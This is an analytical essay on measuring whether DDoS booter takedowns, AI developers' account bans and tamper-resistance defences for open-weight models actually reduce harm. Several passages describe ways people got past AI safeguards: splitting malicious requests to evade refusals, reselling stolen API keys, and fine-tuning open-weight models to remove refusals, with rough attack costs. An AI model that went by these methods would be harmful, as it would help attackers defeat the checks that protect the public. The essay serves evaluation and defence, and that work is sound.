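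The largest fall in the table followed a harsh sentence, but Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, did not conclude that harsh sentences work. They found that other sentences had no visible effect, and suspected that large booters had closed temporarily for unrelated reasons around the time of the Mirai and vDOS cases. They also identified 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of those campaigns, which included 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. Booter operators told the researchers that they would avoid the mistakes convicted operators had made, and that police were unlikely to pursue them across borders.

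This caution also applies to the takedowns, because the researchers looked for unusual dips in attacks and then linked them to known events. With more than a dozen events in the period, some would probably fall near a dip by chance. Differences between countries give the takedown results more support. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia, whose authorities rarely extradite suspects. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, presumably in retaliation.

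The best comparison between countries comes from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that DDoS attacks were illegal. Games usually match players within a country, so most attackers and victims are in the same country, and a British campaign should mainly affect attacks on British targets. The United States did not have the adverts, so it could serve as the control.

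Collier and colleagues indexed the number of attacks in the UK and the US to 100 in June 2016 and compared the slopes of the two lines. During 2017 the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the advertising campaign, attacks in the UK stopped growing, with a slope of −0.1, while attacks in the US grew faster than before, with a slope of 6.8. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, and required no arrests.

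The result suggests that the adverts discouraged new customers, many of whom believed that booters were legal. But the result comes from one pair of countries, and something else could have changed in Britain that winter. Growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. Police elsewhere in Europe later ran similar adverts, with mixed short-term results. Advertising therefore looks promising for its price, but the evidence is weaker than the British figures suggest.

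### Two verdicts on the same seizure

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also evaluated the December 2018 seizure and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers bought attacks from four booters against their own equipment to learn what the traffic looked like. They then searched for similar traffic in records from two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks pass data to one another.

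In the 30 days after the seizure, one provider carried fewer requests to servers that can reflect attacks. Traffic to NTP servers, which computers use to set their clocks, was 40 per cent of its previous level, and traffic to memcached servers, another common type of reflector, was 7 per cent. But Kopp and colleagues found no significant reduction in the traffic from reflectors to victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing a booter's website does little for victims while the reflectors stay online for others to use.

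Collier and colleagues found a fall of about a third in the same period and attributed the difference to the baseline. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with the same periods after it, and did not adjust for season. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a week in November and the Christmas holidays would normally raise that to 1,200. If police act in December and attacks stay at 1,000, a before-and-after comparison shows no change, while a seasonal model shows a 17 per cent reduction. The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of attacks in a normal Christmas period, which the mixed results for 2021 show is hard to produce.

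The two studies also counted different attacks. To avoid false alarms, Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received NTP traffic from more than ten reflectors and the traffic peaked above one gigabit per second. The decoys recorded attacks of any size in ten protocols, and most of the fall was in LDAP attacks, with a smaller part in DNS attacks. A count limited to large NTP attacks could easily have missed this fall.

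The fall in requests to reflectors is the least reliable measure of harm. Kopp and colleagues could not separate attack requests from legitimate ones, or from scans by people looking for servers to abuse. Some of the fall may only reflect booters stopping their scans. Memcached requests fell by 93 per cent, but that figure does not directly measure harm to victims.

The decoy counts are probably the better measure for ordinary booter customers and the people they attack, because the counts include small attacks on home connections. A network operator worried about very large floods has more reason to use Kopp's measure.

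Even decoy counts can miss attacks when booters change their method. From March 2019, the booters' own attack totals rose again while the decoy counts stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues believed that booters were moving from reflection to networks of hijacked devices, which attack victims directly and bypass the decoys. Decoy data alone would have made this shift look like a longer-lasting success.

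### The value of a temporary fall

Vu and colleagues accept that takedowns will not eliminate booters, but they still see value in repeated disruption. It makes the services harder to find, less reliable and less trusted, particularly if police act before school holidays. Vu and colleagues would consider it a significant policy success if casual customers gave up and only skilled attackers remained.

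If the first wave prevented 39 per cent of about 45,000 weekly attacks for six weeks, it prevented roughly 105,000 of the attacks that the Hopscotch decoys would have recorded. Based on the statistical interval, the number could be anywhere from 7,000 to 168,000. The estimate of 105,000 is less than 5 per cent of a year's total at the earlier rate. Some attackers may only have waited, since the counts later exceeded their previous level. Even a delay can help a school that would otherwise have lost its connection during an exam.

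The benefit of takedowns may shrink each time, because police have to gather new evidence for every wave while operators learn to recover faster. In May 2023, the nine booters that had already been seized once took a median of one hour to get back online after registering a new domain. Operators were also moving out of reach, as the share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second.

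Vu and colleagues did find some longer-lasting changes. Almost half of the booters in the first wave closed, and forum users became more likely to describe DDoS attacks as illegal and to fear arrest. These changes could reduce the number of future customers, but no such effect was yet visible in attack volumes by mid-2023. The main argument for repeated takedowns is therefore that they briefly reduce attacks. These reductions are probably most useful at Christmas, when their size is also hardest to measure.

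American authorities seized another 27 domains in December 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *2 Defendants Charged in U.S. Courts as Part of Global Crackdown*. They seized nine more in May 2025, when Polish police arrested four administrators. Several of the administrators had run sites that American authorities had seized before, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

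In September 2026 the US Department of Justice seized NightmareStresser, a booter that reportedly had more than 550,000 users. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, noted that the department had already seized one of its domains in 2022. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reported that officials had by then seized more than 100 domains and charged twelve defendants over eight years. Because a service can return after losing a domain, as NightmareStresser did, the number of seized domains does not show how many services closed.

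The largest recent operation targeted customers as well as sellers. In April 2026, police in 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The wider campaign includes search adverts aimed at young people and the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results.

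Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of these later operations comparable to the one by Vu and colleagues. The combined approach follows the earlier research, but it makes it harder to tell which part works. Police could help by starting the adverts in different countries in different months, so that researchers could again compare places with and without the adverts.

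## Account bans by AI developers

When an AI developer bans an account, usually only the developer can see what the user was doing. Outside researchers therefore depend on what the developer chooses to publish, whereas they could count DDoS attacks themselves.

In early 2024, OpenAI became the first AI laboratory to publish reports on the misuse it had disrupted, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports. A typical case study describes who the users probably were, what they asked the model to do and how the developer responded. Many also list indicators, technical traces such as web domains and server addresses that other companies can use to look for the same people.

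The case studies rarely include the figures an evaluator would need most: the total amount of misuse, the share the developer found, how long each user was active before the ban, and how many users came back. Some omit even the number of bans. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of Russian and Iranian accounts but did not disclose how many, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

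### Why developers publish cases

Developers choose the cases they publish for novelty or variety. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI described its case studies as a sample meant to show the variety of activities it had disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers disruptions between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

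Anthropic hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of emerging threats. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's reports support efforts by governments and industry to prevent abuse. Individual cases are more useful for these purposes than rates of abuse, because investigators at another company can search their own records for a fake newsroom's web domain but can do little with the percentage of a rival's accounts that were abusive.

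A case can also be useful when the misuse had no visible effect. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin operation that tried to exploit American concerns about data centres. The company found no evidence of meaningful spread, but considered the case significant because it showed which messages the operators were testing.

Developers could publish their detection rate as well, but in practice they usually don't know it. They may also have a commercial reason not to publish an estimate, since an honest one could make a company look worse than a competitor that had not investigated.

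### What "disrupted" means

Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, weapons development, biological misuse and unauthorised distillation. In the chapter on conventional weapons, Anthropic says "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the people involved, "which shut down the whole operation". In some of Anthropic's own cases, however, the whole operation did not shut down.

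In Mali, a consultant used Anthropic's model Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform runs on local servers with a local model. The company acknowledges that the ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude and did not affect the platform's deployment.

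A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline. It had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The apparent failure is not evidence that the ban worked, because the test happened before the ban.

### Judging uplift by speed, scale and depth

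Anthropic tries to assess uplift as well as listing what users did. It defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth.

The evidence on speed includes two cases. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. In the other, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for extortion, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

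The clearest example of scale is a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone, tracked 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Depth seems to refer to how technically demanding the work was. For example, a group in China that included two undergraduates used AI agents to search network equipment for unknown security flaws, and one of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

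These figures describe what people achieved with AI. Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement of what the same people would have achieved without it. The investigators write, for example, that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators just a year earlier. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not compare the cases with a matched group of attackers who lacked AI or quantify the difference.

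Anthropic also reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, so AI mainly saved labour. It adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so greater automation does not necessarily mean greater harm.

Even an exact measure of this uplift would overstate what a ban can achieve, because a banned user may still have other AI tools:

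uplift from AI = harm with AI − harm without AI

effect of a ban = harm with the banned model − harm with the next-best tool

Suppose the hacktivist could have broken into 3 organisations without AI and 12 with another company's model. The hacktivist actually broke into 14, so the uplift from AI would be 11 break-ins, but a ban on the first day would have prevented only 2. The next-best tool may be quite good. Several groups used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI.

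Refusal rates can mislead in a similar way. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but it refused less consistently when the user split the work into pieces that looked harmless. The user still built a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, so the refusals clearly reduced the user's ability to build malware by much less than 90 per cent.

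### The 832 banned accounts

Three Anthropic employees published the most detailed statistics on banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's behaviour to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations.

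Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added these components because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

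The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing and that their actions carry more risk. The change in shares does not show that the number of people is growing, because a share can rise while the total falls.

It is also weak evidence about risk among all abusive users. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, as the company notes in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). An account entered the sample only if it was abusive, Anthropic detected and banned it, and investigators had enough detail to map its methods. A change at any of these stages can alter the result.

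In the invented example below, in each half of the year, 10,000 accounts engage in cyber misuse and 20 per cent of them pose a medium or higher risk. The only change is that the developer gets better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts and pays less attention to the others.

| | Low risk | Medium risk or higher | Share at medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abusive accounts, in each half | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
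| Sample from the first half | 320 (4% of the group) | 160 (8%) | 33% |
| Sample from the second half | 200 (2.5%) | 250 (12.5%) | 56% |

The sample shows the same rise that Anthropic observed, although the misuse has not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. As evidence of a real change, they cite a shift in what users asked for. The use of AI to find accounts inside a network that an attacker had already entered rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. But these figures come from the same sample, so a change in selection could have produced them too.

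The problem may get worse in future editions. Anthropic has used the findings to expand its detection of methods associated with high risk scores. If the expanded detection works, next year's sample will contain more high-risk users even if the total number of such users stays the same.

The analysis is much better evidence of what is possible. At least 54 banned users had Claude help them move from one computer to another inside a network, so defenders know that this happens. In these data, the number of methods a user employed was a poor guide to danger. The typical number was 16, and several low-risk users exceeded 30. The group behind a large espionage campaign in 2025 used 30 and received the maximum risk score, mainly because it had set up Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

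### How far influence operations spread

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a measure of effect for influence operations, which try to sway public opinion by deception. Both use the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation by how far its content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | Evidence required | Example from the developers' reports |
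|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread to real communities | False claims on X about a ChatGPT data breach |
| Two | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency |
| Three | Several platforms, with some spread to real communities | IBI, an organisation whose "sovereignty index" praises Russia |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
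| Five | Politicians or celebrities respond to it or amplify it | A fake Russian think tank in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or a call for violence | None |

OpenAI gave its lowest rating to an operation it reported in June 2026, in which fake accounts on X claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found that most of the posts drew little or no engagement, and that no genuine account with a large audience had amplified the claims. The rating is a good reason not to credit the ban with protecting the public from a major deception.

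The Russian operation that OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 was its first in Category Five. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the events behind the rating. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

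This is real evidence of reach, because the operators do not control what a politician says in public. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's ban achieved. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated material was a minority of their work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the think tank's local employees produced most of its original content, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operation with the highest rating may therefore be able to continue quite easily without ChatGPT.

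The operators' reports are also unreliable as evidence of impact. CNA reports that the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Their superiors seem to have had the same problem as anyone who evaluates a campaign by its staff's activity reports, which is that staff can claim results they did not cause.

The scale depends heavily on the kind of outlet that carries the content and much less on audience size. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian-linked operation about the arrest of an alleged cult leader in Argentina. Most of its Facebook pages had only a few hundred followers, but some articles appeared on regional news sites, which was enough to put the operation at the low end of Category Four, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). Channels within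 one operation can also fall into different categories. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI put the Iranian operation's news articles in Category Four and its social media posts in Category Two.

Raters also have to decide borderline cases. Anthropic put a Malaysian operation in Category Two because it had used several platforms without reaching real communities. It put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three after finding matching videos on several platforms, although it had no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The Bangladeshi operation also belongs in Category Two under the definitions in the table.

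A single rating measures an operation's reach only up to the time of the assessment. To measure the effect of a ban, the developer would have to rate the operation again some months later and compare it with similar operations that had kept their access.

### Time from first misuse to ban

A developer can usually tell from its records when a banned user first broke the rules. It could publish the median delay between the first violation and the ban, but the reports mostly give scattered clues about this delay.

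ShinyHunters affiliates attacked other organisations for about three weeks using one stolen API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month. The French advertising agency's fake news sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025. Because the report covers disruptions from December onwards, Anthropic must have banned the agency's account at least eleven weeks later.

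The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had published its first known article about fifteen months earlier, in July 2025. That gap does not measure the detection delay, because the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates Anthropic's detection of the large espionage campaign to mid-September 2025, but an evaluator would also need to know when the misuse began.

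A delay matters more when the harm occurs quickly. The advertising agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles by the time of the ban, but its sites had attracted little genuine engagement, so Anthropic can reasonably describe that disruption as early. Three weeks is very late to ban a data thief who can take over a company's systems in three hours, because the ban can protect only the later victims.

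The median delay before a ban would also understate how long misuse lasts, because it leaves out everyone the developer never caught. Suppose ten people misuse a model, and the developer bans five after two days but never catches the other five, who continue for a year. The median delay is still two days. It is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of the share of abusers the developer catches.

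### Where banned users go

The developers' own cases contain good evidence that users replace banned accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, so banning that person could add 29 to the count of banned accounts. Anthropic expected attempts to open new accounts and built detectors for them. OpenAI described an influence operation called Stop News in October 2024 and encountered it again in 2025.

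Evidence that banned users move to other developers is weaker. Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after OpenAI told it about a user who had returned to ChatGPT. Developers can therefore track people across services if they share information, but this case does not establish that the user turned to Claude because of a ban, since many people use several models at once. A Chinese military researcher, for instance, used Claude alongside a model on an internal network while building software to help suppress air defences.

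Some banned users may barely need to replace the access they lost. OpenAI reported on IBI in August 2026 and rated its reach at the low end of Category Three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* observed that IBI's website stayed online and continued to publish. Outsiders could check for this regularly by visiting the domains that developers list as indicators, much as researchers visited booters every week.

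Criminals who lose an account can also use someone else's. Anthropic describes groups that search public code, mobile apps and websites for exposed API keys and sell the keys through brokers to unauthorised resellers. The buyers get computing power at the victim's expense, and their activity appears under the victim's name. Some attackers broke into a company and then switched to using its keys for their work. One Russian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

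In December 2024, Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access. Customers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on and later named four alleged developers of the group's tools. Counts of such actions measure activity, as counts of booter seizures do. A lasting rise in the price of stolen access, or a fall in the number of sellers, would be evidence of an effect.

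Anthropic reports one case in which a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt failed. Such a failure is closer to an outcome metric than a ban is, because it shows whether determined people got what they wanted, but Anthropic can report only the attempts it knows about.

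### Wrongful bans and appeals

Stolen keys also make abuse appear to come from the legitimate customer, so closing the account may cut off a victim. Bans can also extend to accounts that broke no rules. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing a drone swarm, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning everyone in such a group may be justified, but counting nine bans as nine cases of weapons development would be wrong.

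Appeals provide some information about mistaken bans. Suppose a developer bans 100,000 accounts, receives 4,000 appeals and restores 200 accounts. It could report that it reversed 0.2 per cent of its bans, or that it upheld 95 per cent of the bans that users appealed. Neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong, because some innocent users never appeal, some guilty ones do, and reviewers make mistakes.

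A better method is to have people who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of bans. If they examined 500 and found 15 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3 per cent, or about 3,000 of the 100,000 accounts. The error rate also matters for judging success, because wrongful bans inflate the total. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now uses a verification programme for higher-risk requests that both attackers and defenders make, so that legitimate security researchers can continue their work.

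### What a rising number of bans could mean

A rising ban total, which developers may present as success, can also reflect more misuse or better detection. Other data should change differently under each explanation.

| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Misuse is growing | An unchanged detector finds more abuse, and victims report more AI-assisted crime |
| Detection is improving | The new detector finds abuse in old records that the previous one missed, and outsiders' tips reveal fewer unknown cases |
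| Bans are reducing access | Fewer banned users return, stolen access becomes more expensive, and other services see no matching rise in abuse |

All three can be true at once. Anthropic has some evidence for the first two. Its investigators saw automated attack methods spread from a suspected state group to lone individuals while the company was improving its detectors. The evidence is mostly against the third, since users rotated accounts, stole keys and ran local models. But the company selected these cases for their novelty, and persistent users are more interesting to report on than people who gave up after one ban, so the cases cannot show how often bans work on ordinary offenders.

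A count of zero is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, but attackers may also have had less access to these models or hidden their work better.

Outside tips offer a rough way to estimate the detection rate. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found two after tips, one from OpenAI and one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner. If outsiders regularly sent Anthropic lists of operations they had found independently, it could report how many it had already banned. If it had already banned 15 of 20, its detection rate for operations of that kind would be about 75 per cent, though probably lower for those nobody outside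 had noticed.

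## Malicious fine-tuning of open-weight language models

Some of the people Anthropic banned could carry on because they also ran a model on their own computers. Bans and monitoring do not reach a downloaded model, so this use never appears in a developer's abuse figures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can easily switch off any filter that comes with the model.

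Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model either. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

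Account bans can still limit misuse of the largest open-weight models to some extent. These models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent them from a hosting company, which can close accounts much as OpenAI does. But many modified versions are small enough to run on a laptop. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of language models whose safeguards someone has removed, found that 41 per cent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is within that range.

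An evaluator can measure how much effort it takes to make an open-weight model harmful, and how capable the model is afterwards. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous".

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance can be defined as the least effort that brings a model to a set level of harmful capability:

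tamper resistance at level h = smallest effort after which harmful capability ≥ h

Researchers can measure the effort in training steps, tokens, computing power or money. A training step is one update to the model's parameters after it processes a batch of examples, and a token is a word or part of one. Money is the most useful unit for policy because it can include the cost of experts and data, but steps and tokens are easier to record.

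The model's general ability belongs beside this figure, both as released and after the attack. The four models below are invented.

| Model | General ability as released | Steps to reach the harmful level | General ability at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 200 | 69% |
| B | 70% | 5,000 | 68% |
| C | 70% | 5,000 | 30% |
| D | 35% | 5,000 | 34% |

Model B takes 25 times as much effort to make harmful as model A and is just as useful to honest users. Model C is even better protected because an attacker ends up with a damaged model, although honest users who fine-tune it might damage it too. Model D is as hard to make harmful as B, but few people would use it, so its resistance would protect hardly anyone.

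Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, combine safety and general ability in a single score. They fine-tuned eleven open-weight models for 500 steps each and tested them every 100 steps:

score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average share of correct answers on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps therefore scores higher than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

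One model, which researchers had trained to resist tampering, averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and came last of the eleven. It would have looked very successful if only safety had been measured. The biology test offers four answers to each question, so a model that guessed would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. This one was wrong about 92 per cent of the time, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

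The single score has weaknesses too. A model with safety of 0.8 and capability of 0.4 scores the same as one with safety of 0.4 and capability of 0.8, though the second is much more useful to an attacker. Model C in the table also scores lower because it collapses under attack, which is reasonable if the concern is honest customers but misleading as a measure of misuse. Small differences in the score mean little. The best specially defended model scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for a similar model without the added defence, but each test had only 100 questions, so chance alone could move a result by several percentage points.

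Any such test shows only how much effort the testers' own attacks needed, and a cleverer attacker might need less. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by searching over many settings for each attack. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and finds that the defences developers add in the later stages of training largely fail. It also notes that studies are hard to compare because there is no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance. The main validity problem is that resistance to fine-tuning does not imply resistance to manipulation that takes less effort, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found for the safeguards it examined.

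### Filtering biological-threat text out of the training data

Most safeguards try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on the full collection. For the others, the researchers first removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats, in some cases after a second program had checked whether the document was really about the subject.

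The strictest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. These included many harmless biology documents, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, but they saw no loss of general ability in the model. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers related to biological threats. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. The experiment measured resistance to a fixed attack, but not the number of steps at which a filtered model would become dangerous, which a threshold measure of tamper resistance requires.

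O'Brien and colleagues ask whether this much resistance is enough, and concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack required:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is equivalent to perhaps ten hours on one high-end AI chip, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. The attack also used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training.

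The text itself may be a much greater obstacle. The documents came from a research dataset that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable dataset could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. They add that a dangerous one might be harder to assemble, because theirs was a fairly harmless stand-in. The dataset is the largest expense, but it also has the least evidence behind its estimated cost because, as they acknowledge, nobody yet understands how the quality of such a dataset affects the result.

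Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well with the passage. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing when dangerous subjects come up prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

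Many current models can search the web, so filtering training data probably protects best where dangerous information is hard to find, and least where a search engine returns it. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make it harder to turn models toxic, perhaps because a model doesn't need specialised facts to be abusive.

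The experiment had other limits. The models were small, had no training as chat assistants, and answered multiple-choice questions, which is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, still rates the choice of training data as one of the two most important tools for managing open-weight risks. The other is an audit with full access to the model, including tests of how harmful fine-tuning could make it.

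### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking before releasing the model. Developers had generally assessed open-weight models by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into.

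The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed intact. They then trained it further to score as highly as possible on biology tasks and in hacking competitions.

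The comparison models were o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its threshold for extra precautions. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
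|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, sometimes by a margin too small to distinguish from chance |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Worse on every test | Not compared |

The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from letting the model browse the web, the route that defeated filtering in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. The original model had never refused the hacking test tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve 75 per cent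 of them. An attacker could fail that many times on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

OpenAI's case for release had an absolute part and a relative part. The absolute part was that even the tuned model scored below o3 overall, and o3 was below the High threshold. The relative part concerned marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do:

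marginal risk = harm possible with the new model − harm possible with models already available

On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was available. In the 2026 conference version, they describe the net new harm as limited. For hacking, the only comparison was with o3, so their argument depended on the model's absolute level of capability.

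The study's flaws partly offset each other. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. The true marginal risk in biology was therefore probably smaller than they measured, which strengthens the case for release. But they trained the model on fairly small sets of examples and gave it simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of it than they did. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones.

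OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, made 17 recommendations after a deliberately narrow review. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is a sensible way to improve a test before a launch, but it leaves out any weakness that would take longer to fix.

A more basic difficulty with marginal risk is that small steps add up. If every developer agrees to release a model only when it scores at most 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge, ten releases that follow the rule could still raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

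### How later models change the baseline

The 2025 comparison is out of date. Developers have since released stronger open-weight models, so gpt-oss now adds less to an attacker's options. A developer that repeated the test in late 2026 would compare its model with a much higher baseline and could show a small marginal risk even for a far more capable system. The result of a marginal-risk test therefore needs a date and a list of the models compared.

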